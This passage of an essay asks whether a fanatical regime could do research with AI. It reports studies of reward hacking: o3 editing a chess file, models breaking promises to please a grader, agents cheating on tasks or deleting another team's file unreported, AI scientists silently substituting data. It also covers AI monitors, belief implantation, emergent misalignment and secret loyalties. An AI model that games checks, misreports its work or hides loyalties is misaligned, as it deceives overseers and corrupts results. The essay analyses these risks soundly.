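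An agent can learn part of the skill of large training runs by practising repeatedly on small ones, because a model's errors are easy to measure. But some failures appear only at full size, where one trial occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Only organisations that carry out such runs can learn from these failures, so a regime with few chips would have little of this experience even if its agents were as good as anyone's.

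### Making chips

AI research also depends on chip factories, where the older argument holds up much better. Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps over several months, and a small error at any of them can ruin it. Engineers spend years raising the yield, the share of chips that work. Like the laser builders, Intel did not know which details mattered, so it adopted a policy called Copy Exactly, under which a new factory reproduced everything in the old one that might affect the process, whether or not anybody had shown that it did.

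TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had trouble transferring its skills even with money and full cooperation. In 2023 it delayed its first Arizona factory by about a year, blaming a shortage of skilled workers. The factory has since done well, so the skills can be transferred, but TSMC did it by sending experienced technicians from Taiwan.

China has had a similar experience. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former engineers from the Dutch company ASML, had built a prototype of the machine that prints the finest patterns on chips. Only ASML sells such machines. The prototype produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip.

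AI might learn a lot of this craft, since factories measure almost everything, including yield. But each trial takes months on machines that a fanatical regime mostly cannot buy, and the past measurements belong to a few companies. Toner and colleagues describe this as a shortage of "last-mile" data, the detailed records of a particular real-world job that a model needs to do it well. They add that in many fields even the best experts have to learn from one experiment before they can design the next. Simulation and robotic laboratories can shorten the wait once someone has built them.

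### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI can teach people to work with their hands. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of practical biology tasks, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, against 6.6% in the internet group, a difference well within what chance could produce.

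Very few people in either group finished, so they evidently lacked something other than written instructions, which fits Collins's account. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well over a year old, and a newer model that could watch a beginner through a camera might convey some of what Collins thought needed pointing and touching. Novices are also an extreme case, because even after a purge a regime normally has trained technicians and lacks the people who used to direct them. AI advice is probably more useful to technicians, who already have the manual skills, but the trial did not measure how much more.

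### Skills that belong to a group

Some skills are held by a group rather than by any one person. In a review of Collins's later book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Taber (2013) explains that Collins came to see an important part of tacit knowledge as belonging to society, and that individuals draw on it by living among others who have it. On a smaller scale, members of a research group share knowledge of whose results to trust, which old failure a new problem resembles, and whom to ask.

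Toner and colleagues call work that depends on such things "messy". It has vague instructions, needs a great deal of context, involves other people, and has no clear measure of success. They note that existing tests of AI contain few messy tasks, because clean ones are much easier to mark. So the evidence that AI has mastered research skills comes disproportionately from clean tasks, where it was always likely to do best. A regime that has broken up its research groups and scattered their members is short of the skills for messy work, and it will not learn from new chips which of its remaining laboratories do reliable work.

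Automation may weaken these skills in open societies too. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop doing the work themselves could lose the detailed understanding they need to spot errors, and the closure of decomp.dev shows how quickly a skilled community can break up once AI does its work. This could narrow the gap between a regime and its rivals, because the rivals would be losing some of the same skills. But if its AI fails or falls behind, a country whose experienced researchers are merely out of practice can put them back to work, while a regime that has driven its own abroad would have to start again with beginners.

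## Knowing whether the results are true

A regime whose AI agents are skilled at research still has to know which of their results to believe. Science depends on people willing to say a result is wrong, and fanatical regimes tend to punish them.

Stalin and Mao both removed people who gave them honest information, which taught others to report what the ruler wanted to hear. In January 1937 Soviet statisticians counted about 162 million people in the country. Stalin had announced 168 million three years earlier, ignoring the millions who had died in the famine of 1932–33. The government annulled the census, and the secret police arrested the officials in charge and shot several of them. A new census in 1939 reported about 170 million. In July 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao about the failures of the Great Leap Forward, while local officials were greatly exaggerating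 their harvests. Mao dismissed him and continued the campaign, and most of the famine's deaths came afterwards.

An AI that replaced the officials might also hide bad news. Developers train a model partly by marking its work, and low marks can suppress bad news as effectively as the threat of prison can.

### What a model learns from its marks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. The grader can be a person, a computer program or another AI model. Training responds only to the score, so it reinforces a wrong answer that the grader takes to be right just as much as a right answer. Suppose an official scores a model's reports on a new variety of wheat and gives low scores to those that describe a failed harvest. The model will learn to write fewer such reports, even when the harvest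 did fail, although nobody told it to lie.

Reward hacking happens when an AI scores well by means its designers did not intend. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a simple case from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI. Palisade told OpenAI's o3 model to win a chess game against Stockfish, a program far too strong for it. The model edited the file that stored the position of the pieces. It hacked the game in this or a similar way in 88% of runs and never won a normal game. An older model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of its 123 runs. Anyone who looked at the file would have noticed the edit, but someone who saw only the final score would have recorded a win. A minister who reads only the summaries of a thousand research projects could miss cheating in the same way.

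A model can also work out what its grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect, because a model trying to please its grader and one trying to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues separated the two as follows.

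1. They took versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in one long run of reinforcement learning, without any safety training.
2. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two.
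3. They gave both copies a programming task in which the model first has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can finish the work only by using it.
4. They counted how often each copy broke its promise, over about 300 runs.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% broke the promise | 24% |
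| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version did what it had learned the grader would reward, even though OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite. In one run, the model recalled in its written reasoning that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure, then concluded that it was better to pass the tests. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could get out of trouble by falsifying a report to a regulator.

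The late version had probably become more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than more impressionable in general. Højmark and colleagues also gave the model conflicting preferences from users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law on harmless matters, such as which kind of quotation mark to use in code. Its sensitivity to these other authorities changed little during training, while its sensitivity to the grader rose. They also tested models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat by rewarding any program that passed its tests. Learning to cheat made one of these models much more responsive to the grader's preferences, raising the average shift in its behaviour from 33 to 86 percentage points.

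The 9% matters as much to a regime as the 87%. The same model kept its promise nine times out of ten when it had learned that the grader valued honesty, so a ruler who really rewarded bad news could expect to hear it. Fanatical rulers are unlikely to reward it, because someone certain of a doctrine will sincerely give low marks to findings that contradict it.

The study covers a single training run and short programming tasks, and companies normally add safety training before they release a model. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The study is therefore better evidence that training can produce this tendency than of its strength in models on sale today.

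### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a startup that tests the safety of AI models, began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 current models cheated to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

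The rates run from 0.8% to 62.8%. To see how such rates could affect a research programme, suppose an AI tests 100 ideas, of which 10 work, and recognises all 10. It cheats on some of the other 90, at the rate Gray Swan measured, to make them look like successes, and reports the rest as failures. The last column shows how many of the reported successes would be real.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Reported successes that are real |
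|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 73% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 58% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 37% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 15% |

Even at 8%, more than two in five reported discoveries are false, because most new ideas fail and each failure is a chance to cheat. Models may cheat more or less often in real research than in Gray Swan's scenarios, so the last column is only an illustration. But it suggests that a laboratory using these models needs somebody to check the reported successes and reject many of them.

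The open-weight models that a regime could most easily get are among those that cheat most. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the open-weight models from Nvidia, Moonshot and Z.ai (Zhipu AI's name abroad) ranked near the bottom, although the two worst models were closed. The seven best all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not let anyone download their leading models. A regime could train a downloaded model to cheat less, but it would first need people or programs that can recognise cheating.

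Telling a model not to cheat helps only partly. The security firm Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, reports that explicit prohibitions and the threat of automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But the instructions increased cheating in four of the models, and some of the cheating shifted from looking up answers online to probing the test system itself. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so an official who saw only the pass rate would have overestimated their honest success rate by about 60%.

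Asking the model afterwards is not a reliable check either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five leading models it put through security tests had cheated. When testers later asked the models about this, the models said the cheating was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI also warned that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect, as The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports.

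### Papers by AI scientists

Several research groups have built "AI scientist" systems, which produce research papers without human help. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two that anyone can download, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. To ensure that no model could have seen the answer on the internet, they invented a puzzle in which a program has to learn a hidden rule about rows of coloured shapes.

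In one experiment, researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the examples in the test data. An honest program could then score no more than about 80% or 70%, because its correct answers would not match the wrong labels. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another. It had replaced the official data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, which were quicker to work with, and had not looked at the test answers. The finished paper sometimes did not mention the replacement. Agent Laboratory also replaced the data in two of its 20 runs and did not disclose it either time.

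A second experiment tested how the systems choose which result to publish. Researchers are supposed to pick their best method using one set of data and then test it once on another, because a method picked for its test score may have scored well by luck. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate results and swapped the test scores so that the candidate that looked worst in development had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate 49% of the time, but never chose it with the original scores. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

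Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system deliberately picked a flattering way of measuring its results. The systems usually had no need to, because their designers had let the part that scores each experiment see the test results, and it favoured whatever looked good. Both ran on models now well over a year old, so newer systems may be more careful. But a regime that judged its AI scientists by how impressive their papers looked would build the same fault into a whole research programme.

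### Results that check themselves

The best reply to this argument is that people can check some results without relying on honest officials. For example, anyone can check the prime factors in the RSA records by multiplying them together. Where such a check exists, however intolerant a ruler is, he can find out whether his researchers, human or artificial, have succeeded.

Mathematics increasingly has such a check. A proof checker, of which Lean is the best known, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. Somebody still has to confirm that the theorem as written for the computer is the one people wanted, but nobody has to follow the proof, which may run to hundreds of pages.

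On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A regime with a model this good could therefore produce a great deal of mathematics with a fairly small stock of chips.

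Only some of the results came with proofs that a computer can check. A regime would not need honest mathematicians to tell it whether those proofs were valid. The other results are like ordinary papers, and OpenAI warned that some of them might contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. A proof checker would normally catch a mistake like that.

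Only three of the 722 results were withdrawn, though nobody knows how many errors remain. OpenAI lost little by admitting the mistake within a day, but an official whose ruler had just announced the 722 results as a national triumph would have had a strong reason to keep quiet. A proof checker also cannot determine which theorems matter. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

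### From code-breaking to social policy

Factoring a number is a verifiable task because somebody can check the answer easily and reliably. An open-ended task, such as deciding how to reform a health service, has no such check, and AI seems to do worse at these tasks.

The gap is probably due in part to how developers train models. A computer can mark millions of attempts at a verifiable task, but people have to judge each attempt at an open-ended one, and their judgement is slow and sometimes wrong. If so, the gap is especially bad for a fanatical regime, because AI is weakest at the tasks that depend on human judgement, and the regime's judges are least free to be honest about those tasks.

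The things a regime might want from research lie at different points between the two extremes.

| Aim | What shows whether the result is right | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | The program passes its tests | Seconds to hours |
| Breaking a cipher | The message becomes readable | At once |
| Designing a cipher | Skilled attackers fail to break it | Years, and never for certain |
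| Weapons | Trials on a range | Days to years |
| Medicine | Controlled trials on patients | Months to years |
| Economics | Statistics, mostly the state's own | Years, with other causes mixed in |
| Social policy | Disputed, because the goal is itself political | Often never |

Code looks like the safest of these, but passing the tests is weaker evidence than it seems. The models that Redwood trained learned to edit the test files, and a program can pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody tested. Tests are a good check if the agent cannot change them and whoever wrote them thought hard about what could go wrong.

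Closely related tasks can differ in how easy their results are to check. A regime can tell immediately whether its AI has broken an enemy's code, but it cannot tell whether its own codes are safe unless able people, or able AIs, try to break them and report what they find. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines in the Second World War, suspected more than once that the Allies were reading his messages. The navy's communications experts investigated and assured him that the Enigma machine was secure, although the British had been reading much of the navy's traffic. Dogma may not explain this mistake, since the Germans had also broken a British convoy cipher, which the Royal Navy kept using until 1943.

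A public lie does little harm to a weapons program as long as the engineers can speak privately. North Korea claimed in 1998 and 2009 to have put a satellite into orbit, but foreign trackers found none. Its engineers evidently knew the launches had failed, because they kept changing the rocket, and a launch reached orbit in December 2012. State media had admitted a failed launch that April, when foreign journalists were in the country to watch. Some weapons research is harder to check. A state that stops testing nuclear warheads has to rely on simulations, and only people who understand the physics can judge whether to trust them.

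Whether patients recover is a clear test of a medical treatment, but the result depends on staff recording deaths and side effects honestly over months or years. Economic results are harder to check because the figures usually come from officials who have a stake in them, as with the Soviet census. Independent data can help. In 2022 the economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with the brightness of countries' lights at night, as seen from space, and estimated that autocracies exaggerate their yearly growth by roughly a third. An AI could make many such comparisons, but the regime would have to want the answer. More data helps least with social policy. If the purpose of a law is to purify the nation, no measurement can show that it failed, and the regime does not count the outgroup's suffering against it.

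A regime that mainly wanted to break codes, write software and improve missiles, the work that matters most for its survival, could therefore do much of its research without honest officials. It would do worse at medicine and economic policy, which over decades affect how much it can spend on weapons. A rival with the same AI would also have physicians and statisticians who could publish unfavorable results, so the regime would still need such people to keep up, even where it could do the research without them.

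### One AI checking another

A regime could try having a second AI check the first one's work, as companies already do. How well this works depends partly on what the checker can see. Luo and colleagues had an AI look for four kinds of bad practice in projects by AI scientists. When it read only the finished paper, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. When it also had the code and the logs of every step, it was right 74% of the time, catching 78% of the faulty projects but wrongly flagging 30% of the sound ones.

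In the example of 100 ideas, a model that cheats 8% of the time reports 10 real successes and about 7 false ones, so 58% of its reported successes are real. A checker with that accuracy would pass 7 of the real successes and 1 or 2 of the false ones, which would raise the share to 82% but lose 3 real discoveries. For a model that cheats 62.8% of the time, the share would rise from 15% to only 36%. The checker in the study was a small model from 2025, and a current one would probably do better.

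AISI detects cheating with an AI monitor that reads the full record of a model's reasoning and actions. Its staff repeatedly revised the monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had identified by hand. They still treat its counts as lower bounds because it may miss some cases. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This removes the need for a judge during the test, but someone has to think of the loopholes first, and an agent may find one that nobody planted.

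Catching a cheat may not be enough if other agents have already seen it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could read a shared record of one another's work. When the record was empty, 33% of the agents cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% did. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated. Of the agents that had once seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record. A regime running thousands of copies of a model would have to keep rejected work away from the other copies.

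So a system of AI checkers needs complete logs, correctly labelled examples of cheating, and a way to stop cheats from spreading. A small group of honest people could probably supply all of these. The system also needs a checker with no reason to please the same officials. If they reward the checker for approving results, it will learn to approve them, and a third AI added to check the second would have the same problem. Open societies need independent checks too, and *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) stresses the importance of independent evaluation. But a company can expect outsiders to examine its claims, whereas a fanatical regime tends to treat outside critics as enemies.

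An AI could still give a ruler honest reports that he could not get from his ministers. In Egorov and Sonin's model, an able adviser is dangerous because a challenger can bribe him, and in practice a frightened adviser is useless because he hides bad news. An AI that foreign developers had trained to be fairly honest, running on the ruler's own computer, would have no career to protect and could tell him in private that the harvest had failed. It might not stay honest after the regime trained its doctrine into it. Even without that training, the arrangement would last only until the ruler began having the AI retrained whenever he disliked its answers.

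## Whether an AI made to hold a dogma can still do good research

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a ruler who has to choose between able advisers and loyal ones may get both qualities in an AI. Even dictators have to keep earning the allegiance of the soldiers, officials and workers they rely on, because these people can refuse orders. Advanced AI systems that are "singularly loyal" to one person could replace them.

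Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are worried about coups, in democracies as well as dictatorships, carried out with AI much more capable than today's. They don't expect AI to be loyal to a leader by default, because developers will be under pressure to build AI that puts the law above a leader's orders. But the idea of a loyal AI applies to laboratories too. A regime could trust an artificial chemist with secrets that it would hide from a human one, because the AI has no family abroad and no foreign university can offer it a job.

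But a fanatical regime punishes people for their beliefs as well as their actions, so it would probably want its AI to uphold its doctrine and not only obey orders. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) predicts two possible outcomes. Fanatics whose AIs must conform may lose to rivals whose AIs seek the truth. Or the AIs may copy the fanatics' habit of compartmentalizing, professing the doctrine to users while secretly reasoning from the evidence. The paper offers no evidence for either prediction, but several experiments since 2025 bear on both.

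### What censorship costs Chinese models

China has required some political conformity from AI since August 2023. Its rules oblige companies to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. To study the effect on models, Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, up to 100 times each. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media.

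When Pan and Xu asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

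Pan and Xu tested whether the Chinese models refused more because they were less capable or because they had learned from a censored internet. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller, so a general lack of ability can't explain most of it. Each model refused somewhat more often in Chinese than in English, but that difference was small compared with the gap between countries. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four whose tested version predated the rules. Pan and Xu warn that this doesn't prove the rules caused the refusals.

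What matters for research is whether the censorship makes a model worse at everything else. The best test comes from the American search company Perplexity, which removed the censorship from DeepSeek-R1 and compared the two versions. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Perplexity identified about 300 topics that China censors, wrote factual answers to 40,000 questions about them and trained R1 further on the answers. The original had censored about 85% of a set of sensitive questions, and the new version censored none. (The 85% is higher than Pan and Xu's 36% partly because Perplexity also counted evasive answers.)

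The censored and uncensored versions of R1 scored within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other on three of four standard tests of language and mathematics. On the fourth, the AIME mathematics competition, the censored version was slightly ahead, with 80.96% against 79.8%. If the censorship had been holding R1 back, removing it should have raised the scores. *R1 1776*, Perplexity's own description of the uncensored model, also reports that the model kept its reasoning ability. The comparison would miss any damage from earlier in R1's training that a little extra training could not repair, and Perplexity had a reason to report good results because it wanted people to use its version. But the result agrees with the experience of Jennifer Pan and Molly Roberts, researchers who use Chinese models. Both told the political scientist Rory Truex, in his interview *Will AI Create Permanent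 Dictatorships?*, that these models perform very well on work unrelated to politics.

One reason censorship does little harm to a model's abilities may be that part of it happens outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's online service, when asked about 646 sensitive topics, sometimes returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk". Pan told Truex that DeepSeek's app had deleted an entire conversation about visiting the Great Wall, apparently because Mao Zedong had come up. A filter like this can annoy users without changing how the model thinks, and a regime running the model on its own computers could switch the filter off for its scientists.

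Even censorship inside the model seems to leave its knowledge intact. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 90 questions, chosen because one of the models often answered them falsely. The models sometimes answered correctly, and did so more often after seeing examples of truthful answers to unrelated questions. When asked whether its own answers were true, a censored model judged them nearly as well as an uncensored model did. No method removed all the false answers.

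This looks rather like the prediction that AIs will profess the doctrine while reasoning from the evidence, but it does not require them to inherit anything from their masters. The developers trained the models on what to tell users about a few subjects, and this training did not erase what the models had already learned from trillions of words of other text.

American models also show some Chinese influence. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, and cites a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in AI training data. So an open society's AI may absorb some of a regime's dogma by accident, which would slightly reduce that society's advantage.

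### Insecure code for Tibet

Test scores would not reveal a fault that appears only when a forbidden subject comes up in ordinary work. The security company CrowdStrike looked for such a fault in DeepSeek-R1 and describes its method in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025).

1. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in which a careless programmer could leave a security flaw.
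2. They added a phrase about the customer, such as "for a financial institution" or "run by Uyghurs", which had nothing to do with the task. They tried 121 variants, including one with no added phrase.
3. They ran each combination five times, which made 30,250 requests per model.
4. An AI judge scored the code for security. It was right 91% of the time on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

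With no added phrase, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable, slightly more than the 16% Lawfare gives for a Western open model in the same test. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran a downloaded copy of the model without any outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself.

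CrowdStrike sells protection against Chinese hackers, among others, so it benefits if customers distrust Chinese software. Its headline figure, an increase of "up to 50%", is a rise of eight percentage points in the worst variant. Each variant produced 250 programs, so the Tibetan one had 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. With 120 variants, some large gaps from the baseline would appear by chance, but chance would not concentrate them in the subjects that the Chinese government censors. There is probably a real effect, smaller than the headline suggests.

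The cause is unclear. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that anybody trained R1 to sabotage these customers' code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association affected the code it wrote. Or the names may have been linked to worse code or more suspicious text in R1's training data.

A Chinese laboratory would rarely mention Falun Gong to its AI, so R1's fault would do it little harm. A fanatical regime's scientists would mention their enemies much more often, because they would be using AI to study enemy weapons, read enemy research and plan against enemy defences. An AI whose work got worse whenever those enemies came up would do worst on these tasks.

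### Teaching a model something false

Chinese censorship mostly makes models avoid a subject. A regime that wanted sincere agreement would have to change what its AI treats as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried this with 24 invented facts, one at a time. Their most successful method was to write about 40,000 documents for each fact, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, as if from a world where it was true. They then trained Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, on these documents together with the same number of ordinary web pages.

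One invented fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The trained model gave the wrong temperature when asked and wrote it into software for a smart oven. The error also affected the model's estimate of how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The model kept the false belief through four rounds of argument with another model that pointed out the contradictions. Telling a similarly trained model to reason for longer made almost no difference. Instructing a model without this training to accept the fact worked until somebody challenged it.

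The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the error when they showed it a text containing the law and asked what was wrong.

A satellite in a circular orbit 400 kilometres up must travel at about 7,670 metres per second. An engineer who knew the strength of gravity at the ground but believed that it weakens with the cube of the distance from the Earth's centre would calculate a speed of about 7,440. At that speed, the satellite would fall back into the atmosphere before completing one orbit. An AI that made this 3% error would otherwise be competent.

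The regime would notice if its satellites kept falling, but it would be much slower to notice a false belief about something harder to measure, such as the cause of a disease. Meanwhile, the belief would affect every estimate that depended on it. Slocum and colleagues found that the method works at least as well on larger models, so better AI won't necessarily resist it. However, they tested isolated facts, whereas a political doctrine is a large set of connected claims, many of them about right and wrong. Nobody knows how deeply a model would absorb one.

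### Repeating what it does not believe

A regime might prefer an AI that only repeats the doctrine, since the AI's knowledge would stay intact, but recent work suggests that this has a different drawback. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, for example that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated subjects emergent misalignment. It did not occur in models trained on the same code if the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code to teach a class.

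In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) showed that harmless falsehoods can have the same effect. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. When the question was where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer was Madrid, and a very wrong one was that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. They then asked the trained models unrelated questions designed to reveal malicious attitudes.

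Models trained on the least wrong mathematics gave misaligned answers to these questions 4% of the time, and those trained on the most wrong mathematics did so more than 60% of the time. The pattern was similar in the other three subjects, and the models lost little general ability. A trained model would give the wrong answer when asked an open question, but when it had to choose between answers, it still assigned a higher probability to the true one. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

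A second experiment is closer to what a regime would do. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 recent events that a model knew about and trained it on a false version of each, using two kinds of training data. For the first, they told the model that wrote the answers to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described to that model a coherent world in which the false version was true and told it that it knew this. Both kinds of data made the trained model state the falsehood. The second caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, and the model came to believe the falsehood more fully. Across the 12 events, the more a model still believed the truth while asserting the falsehood, the more misaligned it became.

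Given these results and those of Slocum and colleagues, a regime faces an awkward choice. If its AI comes to believe the doctrine, the belief will spread into related work and cause errors there. If the AI only repeats the doctrine, it will keep its knowledge but may become dishonest about other things, including the research that officials rely on.

It would also be hard to predict how bad the result would be. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran their false data through Meta's Llama Guard, a program that screens text for harmful content, and it flagged at most 2.2% of any dataset. Llama Guard and a second screening model had flagged 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. Testing the trained model should reveal broad misalignment, but other researchers have produced models that misbehave only in response to certain words or situations, and ordinary tests miss this.

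There are several reasons not to make too much of this. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used only Qwen and Gemma models and one training method. The 60% comes from extra training on about 1,700 questions, all with absurd answers, while a regime's doctrine would probably be a small part of what its AI learned. They did not test training a model to stay silent, as the Chinese developers largely do, and they expect it may have different effects. Chinese models don't appear to have become generally malicious. Some of them cheat a great deal in Gray Swan's tests, but so do some American models with no political training of this kind.

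Silence may therefore be the least demanding form of conformity, but it suits a fanatical regime less well than a pragmatic one. Fanatics tend to insist on active agreement, and sometimes change what people must agree with. After Stalin signed his pact with Hitler in August 1939, Soviet newspapers stopped attacking the Nazis, then resumed when Germany invaded in June 1941. An AI that had to hold the current line would have needed retraining each time to undo what it had just learned.

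### Grok's changed instructions

The best-known attempts to change a commercial model's politics had clumsy results. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before each conversation.

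In July xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". It also insulted the president of Turkey, where a court ordered a ban on some of its posts. xAI removed the instruction and apologised. It mainly blamed old code that had been active for 16 hours and had told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was replying to.

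xAI released Grok 4 a day after the worst posts, and it scored at or near the top of several difficult tests. So a company can lose control of a model's politics without any visible harm to its mathematics. Users soon noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before it answered a question on a controversial subject, such as the war in Gaza. The programmer Simon Willison found nothing in its instructions that told it to, and thought that the model had probably worked out who owned it.

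A ruler might like an AI that looked up his opinions without being told to. But he would learn nothing from its advice, and if it did the same while interpreting an experiment, it would report whatever he already thought. The July episode would worry him more, because a few lines of text had led a model to insult a head of state. Those lines were in the prompt, which is the easiest part of a model to fix, while faults that come from training are harder to find.

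### Whether the loyalty would last

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the next month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

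This shows that a company with some of the world's best researchers can't yet count on making an obedient model. It can succeed with further work, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November and which cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests. But OpenAI could delay the release only because its staff tested the model honestly and told their superiors that it had failed. In a fanatical regime, staff would have to report that the Leader's own AI is disloyal. A regime that wants a loyal AI therefore needs people who will report such failures, though perhaps only a few dozen, and they are among the people it finds hardest to tolerate.

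Those few dozen would also have great power over the ruler. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a developer could give an AI a secret loyalty, which it would hide in tests and pass on to the later models it helped to build. They are thinking mainly of a company's chief executive, but an engineer in a ministry could do the same. The ruler would have to worry about betrayal by whoever trained the model, rather than by any of his thousands of scientists, and he probably couldn't check the trainers' work himself. If the regime had downloaded the model from abroad, he would have to worry about the foreign company too.

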